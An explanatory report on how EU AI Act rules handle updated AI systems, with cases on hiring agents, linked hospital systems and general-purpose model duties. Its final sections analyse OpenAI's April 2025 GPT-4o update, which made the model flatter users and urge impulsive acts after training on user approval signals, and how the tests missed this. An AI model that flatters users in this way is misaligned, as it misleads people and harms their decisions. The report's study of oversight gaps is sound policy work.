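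If the provider did exclude hiring and the agent sorted the applications anyway, the draft leaves the manager's employer and the provider to argue about who is at fault. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) advises providers to start with an inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. This is practical because, even if nobody can list every plan the agent might make, someone has to grant it access to each system, and it can't rank applicants without access to the applications folder.

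### Whether an updated system is still the same one

The rule on substantial modification depends on someone being able to tell whether an updated system is still the one the provider assessed. In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) proposes that a system remains the same if it keeps the same function, the same requirements for working properly (such as accuracy, fairness and explanation), and the same level of meeting those requirements.

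Ferrario's example is software that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak among older patients, the provider retrains it on new hospital data in overnight updates for about a month, and also adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation. Meanwhile, the hospital's engineers make their own changes. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists nothing essential has changed, but many clinicians think the system needs a full reassessment. By Ferrario's test, it has become a different system unless the provider had determined the changes in advance.

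The test is useful because a provider can't rely on stable accuracy alone to argue that an updated tool is the same system. A hiring vendor that adds video analysis takes on new requirements regardless of its error rate. But taken literally, the test would also treat any tool that improves as a new system. Ferrario's level also combines several measures into one, which can hide a loss. If a tool's fairness score fell from 90 to 84 while its accuracy rose from 88 to 94, a simple average would stay at 89. Ferrario offers the test as a way to structure audits, not as a validated procedure, and an auditor would do better to look at each measure separately.

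Ferrario also argues that the Act has no test of its own for whether two copies in use at the same time are the same system. This matters when twelve retailers use one hiring tool with different weights. If the tool is found to treat older applicants unfairly at one retailer, the others need to know whether the finding applies to them. A record of each retailer's version and settings would give them most of the information they need.

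One reply to the identity argument is that product law has never needed a theory of when a product stays the same. When a press is repaired, authorities decide case by case whether the repair raised the risk beyond what the maker had assessed. The European Commission has taken this approach to software under the Cyber Resilience Act. According to CERRE's summary of the draft guidance, an assessor should ask whether an update opens new routes for attackers, enables new kinds of attack, or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. The draft gives examples of updates that do and do not cross this threshold. The Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* announces practical guidance for manufacturers and developers.

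This reply works well when someone makes a specific change at a known time, such as replacing the model. The vendor can compare the two versions and ask what became riskier, without having to decide whether they are the same tool. It works less well if the vendor also judges the case, because the vendor has an interest in finding nothing new. Security experts also have fairly well-developed lists of attacks to check, while how a ranking can become unfair depends more on the job and the applicants.

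### Changes that users cannot see

An update that needs no new assessment can still mislead the people who use the tool. Suppose a recruiter has learned over two years that applicants who score below 60 rarely do well. After a planned retraining, an application that used to score 58 now scores 66. The recruiter cannot tell whether the tool now assesses the application more accurately or just gives higher scores in general.

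*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) analyses this problem, in which users cannot work out why the same input now gives a different output. Sometimes nobody recorded the relevant information, sometimes it is in a technical file that users never see, and sometimes users receive it in a form they have no time to interpret. The Act requires the instructions for use to describe pre-determined changes, so the recruiter's employer should know that retraining may happen. But the recruiter cannot learn from those instructions that retraining happened last week and changed the scores.

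Ferrario and Hatherley do not want every update to trigger an assessment, or even a notice, because users would soon ignore the notices. They propose thresholds so that users hear only about changes large enough to affect how much they should rely on the system. Their argument is conceptual and supported by a medical illustration, so it does not show how often updates mislead users. Still, they identify a gap in the case-by-case approach, which only decides whether a new assessment is due. The vendor could fill this gap at little expense by running 200 old applications through both versions and showing recruiters how many moved from one side of the cut-off to the other.

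### Drift that is foreseen but not predictable

Some systems change without an update. An agent that keeps notes from earlier tasks may rank applicants differently next month because it has stored recruiters' comments on the last hiring round. A vendor could write in its first assessment that the agent adapts to its users, then claim to have foreseen everything the agent later does. If authorities accepted that claim, even the systems that change most could avoid new assessments.

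The word "pre-determined" in Article 43(4) is the best textual answer to that claim, provided that an agent that accumulates notes counts as a system that continues to learn. Nannini and colleagues go further, concluding that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements.

Whether an updated agent needs a new assessment depends largely on whether its changes are "untraceable". The vendor can log every action, save the agent's notes, and have the agent rank the same test applications each week. If the results fall outside the limits in the technical file, the vendor can restore the earlier notes. The vendor still cannot predict how the agent will change, but the Act allows retrained networks, and nobody can predict all of their outputs either. Tracing and limits should therefore be enough for many hiring agents, although weekly tests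 will miss problems that arise only with unusual applicants. A vendor that cannot run such tests could clear the notes before each new vacancy, but the agent would then repeat mistakes recruiters have already corrected.

### Guidelines still to come

The Commission is legally required to write guidelines on how the rules on substantial modification work in practice, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96*. In January 2026, Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* reported that the AI Office was drafting guidance on a range of practical issues, to be developed during the year. In June, CERRE still described the guidelines on modification as forthcoming, and they do not seem to have been published by early December. The Commission's draft on classification repeats the three situations in which a customer becomes a provider and leaves the details to separate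 guidelines on Article 25, which were also in preparation.

CERRE recommends that the guidelines sort changes by where they occur: in the model, in the tools and data around it, in its safeguards, or in the arrangements for human oversight. It also recommends lists of changes that do and do not count, written for engineers as well as lawyers. These lists would help most with changed weights and replaced models, where the Act gives the least guidance. CERRE wants the rule to generally exclude routine updates. Because many small changes can add up, it suggests that the AI Office consider a periodic check of their combined effect, though it warns that this would add to providers' work.

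Even good guidelines will help less if they come late, because a vendor that launches a hiring tool after 2 December 2027 has to list its planned changes in the first assessment and needs time to test them before that assessment.

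## Monitoring and inspecting linked hospital systems after sale

An update that needs no new assessment can also change how other products behave. CERRE illustrates this with a large hospital that uses four AI systems from four vendors before, during and after surgery. Each system has passed its own conformity assessment and works acceptably by itself. The hospital's clinical information system passes one system's output to the next.

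| System | What it does | What it takes from another system |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score | Estimates the risk of death within 30 days or of a major complication | – |
| Anaesthesia adviser | Suggests doses during the operation | Risk rating, which makes it more cautious with high-risk patients |
| Ward alarm | Warns staff when a patient's vital signs worsen | Risk class, which sets how easily the alarm goes off |
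| Bed planner | Helps allocate beds and plan discharges | The ward alarm's estimate of how likely a patient is to deteriorate |

The provider of the risk score now recalibrates it, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The change plan covered this update, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. Nobody changed the other three systems, but CERRE warns that the anaesthesia adviser and the ward alarm may now receive inputs outside the range their providers validated them for.

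### A patient whose alarm stays silent

Suppose the hospital treats a risk above 5% as high. The old version of the score overestimated the risk for fit older patients and gave one such patient, a woman of 81, a risk of 6%. The new version gives her 4%, which is closer to the truth, so she now counts as low-risk. The ward's heart-rate alarm goes off above 110 for high-risk patients and above 125 for low-risk ones, because the looser limit prevents many false alarms. Two days after her operation, the woman bleeds internally and her heart rate rises to 118. The alarm doesn't go off, although it would have with the old score.

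The score has improved, and the alarm works as designed. But the alarm's provider tested the looser limit on patients whom the old score rated low-risk, few of whom were over 80. The bed planner also receives a low estimate of deterioration and may suggest sending the patient home early. Staff could take the agreement between the systems as confirmation, although the systems all rely on the same changed score.

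Few people are in a position to notice the problem. An anaesthetist who sees an unusual dose suggestion may put it down to the patient. Nurses complain about false alarms but don't notice when an alarm fails to sound. The risk score's provider sees its predictions match real outcomes better than before, so it has little reason to suspect a problem. That leaves the ward alarm's provider and the hospital, and only the hospital has data from all four systems.

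### Whose monitoring covers the link

The European Commission's *Article 72* requires each provider to collect and analyse data on its system's performance for as long as the system is in use. The data, which may come from deployers or other sources, must allow the provider to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems. The European Commission's *Recital 155* adds other devices and software to this analysis.

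This duty clearly fits the ward alarm, because its provider designed it to read a risk class. It is harder to apply to the risk score, whose provider built it to help doctors plan operations and may not know that other vendors' products use it. That provider might reasonably consider its monitoring complete if predicted deaths match actual deaths, which it can check only 30 days after each operation.

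The ward alarm's provider could spot the change much sooner by counting how many patients arrive in each risk class. If the share of high-risk patients fell from 30% to 22% after the update, and 100 patients arrived each week, the provider would have about an 80% chance of detecting the fall within two weeks, without anyone checking whether the alarms were right. Ferrario and Hatherley describe this kind of drift monitoring as standard engineering practice. The monitoring software compares incoming data with the data used in development and flags differences above a threshold. Some developers let the threshold follow recent data to avoid false alarms, but the software might then fail to flag the new mix of patients. Ferrario and Hatherley also note that engineers can use the resulting records more easily than clinicians can, so a warning that helps the vendor may be of little use to ward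 staff.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, the original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for providers' monitoring plans, with a list of required elements, by 2 February 2026. In July 2026, the European Union replaced this requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, so that providers can fit their monitoring to their own organisation. Flexibility makes sense because the maker of a ward alarm and the vendor of a hiring tool need to watch for different problems. But a binding list could have required every provider to name the systems that feed its product and explain how it will learn about their updates, which the voluntary template can only suggest.

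The guidance may arrive three months before the high-risk rules apply to hiring tools and 11 months before they apply to medical devices. Device makers already have monitoring plans under medical device law and can add the AI elements to them if the protection is equivalent.

### What the hospital has to do

The hospital is the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, assign competent staff to oversee the system, monitor how it works and, where relevant, inform the provider. A deployer that controls the input data must also make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose.

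The risk class is input data for the ward alarm, but it is unclear whether the hospital controls that data. The hospital connected the two systems and could disconnect them, but it has no say in how the vendor calculates the score. If the connection counts as control, the hospital must check the new scores before the alarm uses them. Otherwise, it may pass them on unchecked.

The check takes little work if the vendor supplies both versions. The hospital could run them on its last 500 surgical patients and count how many change class. If many do, it could keep feeding the old score to the alarm until the alarm's provider has tested the new one. In the meantime, doctors would see one risk estimate while the alarm used another, which could cause confusion, and the score's provider would have to keep the old version running.

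If the hospital has reason to think that the alarm presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and stop using the alarm. But nurses working without the alarm may miss more patients than the alarm does. Applying the tight limits to everyone might be safer, if the instructions allow it, but it would bring back the false alarms.

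Deployers must also keep any logs they control for at least six months. To explain the 81-year-old's case, an investigator needs to know which version of the score was running, which class it sent and which limit the alarm applied. Two vendors and the hospital may each hold part of that record. Article 26 does not require anyone to combine the parts, so the hospital should ask for this in its contracts.

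### Corrective action when each system seems to comply

Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider that has reason to think its system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. It must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system presents a risk, the provider must investigate the causes with any deployer that reported the problem, and tell the authorities and the notified body that issued the certificate.

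The article covers one system at a time, so both providers can argue for doing nothing. The score's provider can say that its product has improved and stayed within its plan, and the alarm's provider can say that its product is unchanged. The alarm's provider has the weaker argument, because it chose to make the alarm depend on another company's score, and an alarm that misses bleeding patients may no longer be accurate enough, whatever the cause. Restoring the old score would bring back worse estimates for elderly patients, so it is probably better to correct the alarm. CERRE considers it unclear how to divide responsibility between the providers and the organisation that connects their systems.

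The alarm's provider can prepare only if it hears about the update. CERRE finds that the Act largely does not address how companies tell one another about changes. The written agreements that Article 25 requires between providers and their suppliers may not help, because the hospital connected two finished products whose vendors may have no contract with each other.

The hospital could close this gap when it buys the systems. Its contract could require the score's vendor to give a month's notice of every update to each vendor whose product uses the scores, along with a comparison of old and new scores. A large hospital can probably insist on this more easily than a small clinic.

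### Incident reports that nobody thinks to write

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a provider to report a serious incident as soon as it has established a link between the incident and its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The provider must do so within 15 days after it or, where applicable, the deployer learns of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

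For AI in medical devices, however, the Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights. Medical device law covers the reporting of deaths and sets similar deadlines. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* describes a similar division for sectors such as critical infrastructure that already have equivalent reporting duties.

This spares companies from reporting the same event twice, but it could split up the evidence. If the bed planner is a high-risk system but not a medical device, its incidents would be reported under the AI Act and the alarm's under device law. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers incidents that "directly or indirectly" lead to harm. Device law also covers incidents that might have led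 to death or serious harm, such as when an alarm fails to sound but a nurse happens to check on the patient.

After reporting an incident under the AI Act, the provider must investigate it. The provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause, and device law has a similar rule. But if the report names only the ward alarm, the provider of the score may never hear of the death. That provider could then release its next update on schedule and retire the version needed to explain the death.

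The deadlines also depend on someone recognising an incident. Internal bleeding is a known complication of surgery, so the doctors may see no reason to suspect software. Hospitals have often failed to report device problems that were more obvious. In 1986 the General Accounting Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, found that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA, and that serious problems were less likely to be reported than minor ones. The share is probably higher now, because a later US law obliges hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries. Many surgeons also reported ruptured PIP implants only after the scandal broke. Surgeons can see a rupture when they remove the implant, but a missing alarm can be detected only from the logs.

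### How long a rise in errors takes to show

The hospital could look for a rise in errors without waiting for reports. Suppose doctors review 100 of the alarm's decisions each week and decide whether each was right. The error rate used to be 2%, and after the update it is 3%. The hospital accepts a 5% chance of a false warning and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The number of cases it needs is approximately:

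n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here p₀ is the old error rate and p₁ is the new one, while 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With error rates of 2% and 3%, n is about 1,400 cases, which take 14 weeks to collect. The hospital would expect 28 errors in those cases at the old rate and 42 at the new one, and it would react at around 37.

By then the update has probably caused about 14 extra errors among the reviewed cases alone. If the score's provider releases a new version every quarter, it will also have just replaced the version under study. The result would still show that something went wrong, but not whether the current version has the same problem.

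Other situations can be much better or worse:

| Situation | Reviewed cases needed | Time after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Errors rise from 2% to 3% | 1,400 | 14 weeks |
| Errors rise from 2% to 6% | About 120 | Just over a week |
| Rise from 2% to 3%, but the hospital must first estimate the old rate | 3,000 before and 3,000 after | 30 weeks |
| Rise from 2% to 3% only among older patients, 20 cases a week | 1,400 older patients | 70 weeks |
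| Ten hospitals pool their data, but only two link the alarm to the score | 31,000 | 31 weeks |
| Those two hospitals pool their data separately | 1,400 | 7 weeks |

Pooling data from all hospitals can make the problem harder to see, though it may save time. If the error rate rises by an average of one percentage point at the two hospitals that link the systems and stays the same elsewhere, the average across all ten rises only from 2% to 2.2%. The alarm's provider therefore needs to know which customers connect its product to which other systems.

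This update affects older patients most, and a rise confined to them would take 70 weeks to detect. By then, the hospital may have deleted its logs from the first weeks, because the Act requires it to keep them for only six months. Weekly checks would reveal large changes sooner, but the hospital would need a stricter threshold for each check to avoid too many false warnings from repeated testing.

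Monitoring error rates therefore catches large failures well but is slow to detect small ones. Tracking the mix of risk classes is faster because it needs no verified outcomes, but it can't show whether a change harms anyone. Providers need both, and they need to review more cases when the inputs change.

### What notified bodies audit

Springlex's *Annex VII* sets out how notified bodies follow up on certified AI providers. They must periodically audit each provider to check that it maintains and applies its approved quality management system. They have access to the premises where the provider designs, develops and tests its systems, and they may run additional tests on the certified systems. The European Union extended these audits to AI in medical devices and some other products in July 2026.

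The annex does not specify how often audits must take place or require any to be unannounced. Medical device law does require unannounced audits, at least for now, but no such rule covers the face-recognition company from the stadium example. The company's notified body could reserve the right to make surprise visits in their contract, but a body that competes for customers has little reason to do so unless its rivals do the same.

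The additional tests are optional too, so a notified body could audit a company for years without running its software. To find the hospital's problem, a notified body would have to run the ward alarm on risk classes from the updated score. It may not know that the score has changed, because a different notified body may have certified the score. Each of the four vendors could have a different notified body visiting its offices, and none of these bodies is responsible for examining the whole chain at the hospital.

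The rules on reporting changes don't solve this either, because they concern changes to the certified product, and nobody changed the ward alarm. Under Annex VII, the provider of a certified biometric system must tell its notified body about any change that could affect compliance. The body then decides whether to require a new assessment or add a supplement to the certificate. For AI in medical devices, device law governs such changes.

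No notified body audits high-risk systems that go through internal control, which include hiring tools and most other high-risk systems outside product law. The bed planner may be one of them. If its provider intends it only for hospital administration, it is probably not a medical device. It would then be high-risk only if it fell within one of the Act's listed uses, and its provider alone would assess it. For such systems, a public authority's inspection may be the only outside check on whether the provider's monitoring works.

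### Inspections without notice

Public authorities have stronger powers than notified bodies. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), the EU's general law on market surveillance, lets them inspect premises and check products without notice. They may also obtain samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. The AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets authorities use these inspection and sampling powers remotely.

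Providers must also give authorities full access to technical documentation and to training, validation and test data, according to the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. Authorities can see the source code only if they make a reasoned request, they need the code to assess conformity, and their other tests and checks have proved insufficient.

AI Office officials may enter business premises, copy data, question staff and seal records when investigating systems that the office supervises. They may also order a company to keep data and explain how its system works. But AI in medical devices is largely outside the office's remit, so national authorities would normally inspect the hospital's vendors. Device law also lets those authorities inspect professional users' facilities where necessary, which could include the hospital.

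In a surprise inspection of software, inspectors could first check the version by comparing a digital fingerprint of the running program with that of the assessed version or of an update within the plan. They can then look in the logs for missing periods, updates that the provider never documented and warnings that nobody followed up. They can also run test cases through the live system and compare the results with the figures in the technical file.

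An unannounced visit helps inspectors less here than it would have at PIP's factory. A company that runs its software on its own servers can switch versions in seconds, before inspectors begin testing. Authorities could do better by buying access under a cover identity and testing the system over several weeks, because the company wouldn't know which customer was the inspector. They would probably need a hospital's help if only hospitals can buy the product.

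In CERRE's example nobody is hiding anything, so an announced inspection would work just as well. Inspectors could take the records of 1,000 former patients, run them through the alarm with the old score and again with the new one, and list the alarms that disappeared. Doctors would then need to check only those cases to see which patients had been in danger. This could take days instead of 14 weeks, because it compares both versions on the same patients. Inspectors would need a working copy of the old score and records detailed enough to replay, so hospitals have a good reason to keep logs longer than six months.

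How often authorities will do this depends on their staff. The European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* explains that each member state must appoint at least one market surveillance authority for AI. Late appointments helped to delay the high-risk rules. The 2026 regulation requires that the AI Office receive adequate resources, but the amount depends on later budgets. The French agency that supervised PIP also had strong powers, but too few inspectors to use them regularly.

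The AI Office may reclaim the full cost of its work from a company that breaks the rules. This helps pay for successful investigations, but not for routine inspections that find nothing wrong. National authorities with few experts could start with systems that no notified body audits and with hospitals that link several products. They could request version histories and input records remotely before deciding where to send inspectors.

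## General-purpose models and the ChatGPT update of April 2025

Inspectors at the hospital could compare each system with the purpose and test results in its technical file. The general-purpose models behind many AI products have no such file for any particular use, and their developers change them often. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made the model so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. European law did not require an outside assessor to approve the update, and still would not.

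### Five days in April

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, staff could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

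OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, developers trained the model on examples of good answers. They then had it write new answers, scored these with several reward signals, and adjusted the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means an answer was bad, but people also tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes had each looked beneficial separately, but together they weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

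### Why the tests missed the flattery

OpenAI checked the update in four ways before releasing it to everyone:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly misuse by malicious users, and answers on topics such as suicide and health | Did not stop the launch |
| Trial with a small share of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, preferences between two answers, patterns of use | Users liked it |
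| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | General impression of the model's behaviour | Some felt it was slightly off |

None of these checks specifically measured flattery. OpenAI trusted their good results over a few testers' impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed because it measured whether users liked the model's answers, and OpenAI had just trained the model to produce answers that users like. A larger trial would have given the same misleading result with greater statistical confidence.

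A direct test for flattery would have needed only a few hundred questions. Suppose the old version agrees with a user's false claim 10% of the time and the new version 20% of the time. Asking each version about 160 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% chance of a false warning. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published principles for its models discouraged it. OpenAI could therefore have foreseen and measured the fault, but its release process included no test for it.

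Some other faults are hard to find before release. Suppose an update leads one user in 100,000 to make a seriously harmful decision within a week. A week-long trial with 50,000 users would more likely than not contain no such case, but a week of use by 500 million people would produce about 5,000. Monitoring after release is the only practical way to find faults this rare, and it found the fault in the April update fairly quickly. OpenAI could also restore the old version in a day, whereas removing PIP's implants required surgery.

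Users had little chance to notice what had changed. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle, so it did not announce it in advance, and its release notes contained too little detail. OpenAI later promised to announce even subtle updates, to test for flattery, and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good.

Nearly everything known about the tests comes from OpenAI. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), an outside account, draws on publicly reported information. The main points are credible because they embarrass the company. But OpenAI did not publish the trial's size or the test scores, so outsiders cannot judge how clear the warning signs were.

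### No stated purpose, no assessed baseline

The maker of the retina software has stated its purpose, so an assessor can count the diseased eyes it misses. People use ChatGPT to draft contracts, practise Spanish or talk about a divorce, and no single error rate covers all these uses. A change to the model can also improve one use and harm another. For example, an encouraging tone may help a nervous writer but harm someone who wants to stop taking a necessary medicine. CERRE notes that the intended purpose and risk class of general-purpose and agentic systems are harder to determine.

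The AI Act distinguishes between a model, such as GPT-4o, and a system built around it, such as ChatGPT. Conformity assessment and the rule on substantial modification apply only to high-risk systems. A general assistant is not normally high-risk, although a customer can make it so. Nobody had therefore assessed ChatGPT for a defined use, and OpenAI could compare the April version only with earlier versions that it had approved itself.

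A company that builds a high-risk system on someone else's model has a baseline, but only for its own system. Suppose a hiring tool runs on a model that an update makes more agreeable. When a recruiter types that a candidate seems weak, the tool now finds more reasons to agree. The tool's vendor can detect this by repeating its hiring tests, but it may not know to repeat them if the model's developer doesn't announce the update. The developer has little reason to run such tests itself, because it never offered the model specifically for hiring.

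### What the AI Act requires instead of a certificate

Articles 51 to 55 of the AI Act regulate the model itself. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information about the model to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there. Free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

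Stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk, which is the risk of large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model reaches that threshold or the provider learns that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as having systemic risk.

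The threshold dates from 2023. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models could exceed it in the following months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. A low threshold extends the duties to models that are no longer among the most advanced, which leaves less time to supervise the most advanced models.

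Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. These duties continue for as long as the model exists. In the Commission's view, a model's life begins with its main training run, and later updates by the same provider do not create a new model. The April version of GPT-4o would therefore have been the same model as its predecessor, and OpenAI's existing duties would have covered the update.

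Harmonised standards for these duties do not exist yet, so a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives the details for now. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI among its signatories. Meta is not on the list, and xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Companies that have not signed must show in another way that they comply.

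The Code offers less legal protection than a harmonised standard, because following it does not create a presumption of conformity.

### The framework and the model report

The safety chapter, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), requires each company to write a safety framework. The framework describes how the company will find, measure and reduce systemic risks. Four risks are compulsory:

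- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

For each of these, the company defines measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and sets the safeguards that each tier requires. It also estimates when its models will reach the next tier. It must review the framework at least once a year, or sooner if something such as a serious incident casts doubt on it.

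Before releasing a model, the company writes a model report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions they would stop being acceptable. The report includes the relevant test results and at least five randomly chosen examples from each test, so that officials can read actual answers as well as scores. The company must give the AI Office the report by the release date. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may submit a shorter report first and the full one up to 15 business days later.

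The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the model goes on sale. The procedure resembles internal control, except that the authority receives the file without asking for it.

### When a change requires a new report

The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for acceptable risk no longer holds. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives several examples. Further training may have changed the model's capabilities or tendencies, the company may have connected the model to new tools, or customers may have begun to use it in new ways. A serious incident or near miss can also be a reason, even if it involved a similar model from another company.

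If the company deliberately changes the model, it must complete a full risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. It must also renew the reports on its most capable models every six months, unless an exception applies.

| | High-risk AI system | Model with systemic risk, under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The Act's requirements, applied to the intended purpose | The provider's own case that the risks are acceptable |
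| Assessor before release | The provider or a notified body | The provider, usually with outside evaluators |
| Changes that need a new assessment | Unplanned changes that affect compliance, and unplanned changes of purpose | Changes that materially undermine the provider's case, planned or not |

The Code's rule on changes is better in one respect than the rule for hiring vendors, who can avoid a new assessment by describing a change in advance. A model provider gains nothing by doing this, because a planned change can undermine its case just as an unplanned one can. But the Code's rule is weak in that the provider itself decides whether a change is material.

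### Similar models and outside evaluators

A new model can qualify for lighter treatment if it is at least as safe as a reference model. Samwald and colleagues set three conditions. The company must foresee no materially different way in which the new model could cause harm. On simple benchmarks, the model must score no higher than the reference, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. There must also be no known difference between the two models that could materially increase the risk. A model that qualifies on every systemic risk it poses needs no outside evaluation or six-monthly report.

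This saves work on models that add little risk, such as a smaller and cheaper version of an existing one. But benchmarks mainly measure what a model can do, and a version that flatters users more may solve as many maths problems as its predecessor. The third condition covers changes in a model's tendencies only if the company knows about them or has reason to suspect them.

The rules for choosing a reference model are also lenient. The reference model must normally have been through a full risk assessment, but a model that was on sale before the Code was published can qualify without one. The Code does not clearly prevent a company from using one similar model as the reference for the next, so small increases in risk could add up, as small losses can in medical software.

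Other models need independent outside evaluators, who must not depend financially on the company and must have expertise in the risk they test. The company must give them enough time, and under the Code at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Where appropriate, the company also gives them access to a version with few or no safeguards, because testing the normal version may show only that it refuses dangerous requests. If the company looks early and still finds nobody qualified, it may proceed without an outside evaluation, but it must allow for the added uncertainty.

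The company chooses its evaluators, as a manufacturer chooses its notified body. Evaluators have less power than notified bodies because they issue no certificate and cannot stop a release. A company therefore gains less from choosing a lenient evaluator, but it can also ignore a critical one more easily. The company must attach any available outside reports to its model report, which helps because the AI Office can then see what the evaluators found, within the limits of confidentiality.

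After release, the company must also give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to its most capable versions. It may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings if they meet certain conditions, and it can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. These evaluators could find faults that the company's own tests were not designed to detect.

### When a customer becomes the provider of a model

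Customers can also retrain a model for their own purposes. The European Commission treats them as providers of a new model only in exceptional cases, when the modification uses more than one-third as much computation as the original model's training.

Suppose a developer trained a model with 6 × 10²⁵ calculations. A customer would become the provider of a modified version if modifying the model took more than 2 × 10²⁵ calculations. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples probably takes less than a millionth of the original amount. If the customer does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the limit for a model with systemic risk is one-third of the Act's 10²⁵ threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, which is one-sixth of the limit that would apply here if the customer knew the figure.

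The high compute threshold spares thousands of small companies duties they could not fulfil, and compute is easier to measure than changes in behaviour. But it is a poor guide to those changes, because a small amount of training can remove a model's safeguards or make it flatter its users. The guideline would not have mattered in April 2025, since OpenAI was already the provider. A customer who fine-tuned GPT-4o to be equally flattering would almost certainly have stayed below the threshold.

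### The April update under the Code

The incident predates all these rules. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The incident is still a useful test of the Code, assuming GPT-4o counts as a model with systemic risk.

The update was a deliberate change to the model's tendencies, so the Code could have required a full risk assessment before release. But that requirement depends on what the provider knows. OpenAI expected a subtle change, and most of its test results supported that expectation, though the tests had missed the problem. OpenAI could have concluded in good faith that its case for acceptable risk still held. The only evidence against that conclusion was the testers' doubts, which may have been too vague to count as reasonable grounds.

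It is also doubtful whether flattery is a systemic risk. The Code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, but GPT-4o's flattery was an accidental result of training. The Code also mentions public mental health as a possible risk, which fits better. But a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can also flatter users. A cautious provider would include flattery in its assessment, but the AI Office might find it hard to penalise a provider that left it out.

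Other parts of the Code would have been more useful. It requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which is close to what OpenAI's expert testers did. Their findings would have formed part of a formal assessment, and an outside evaluator might have tested for flattery. But 20 business days of testing would have delayed the update by about a month, and OpenAI would have had an incentive to classify the new version as similar to the old one.

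The AI Office could not have acted in time. After approving an updated report, a company has five business days to send it. If OpenAI had approved an updated report on 24 April, it could have arrived after the company restored the previous version.

OpenAI would have had to file an incident report within 15 days of learning that the model had caused serious harm to someone's health, including mental health. OpenAI's accounts describe a risk to users' mental health but no particular injury, so the duty might not have applied. The incident could still have counted as a near miss and required a new model report. Regulators would then have learned about the missing test and could have asked other companies whether they lacked it too.

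### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models and restrict their access to the market, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office does not certify products, except that it arranges the assessment of a few high-risk systems.

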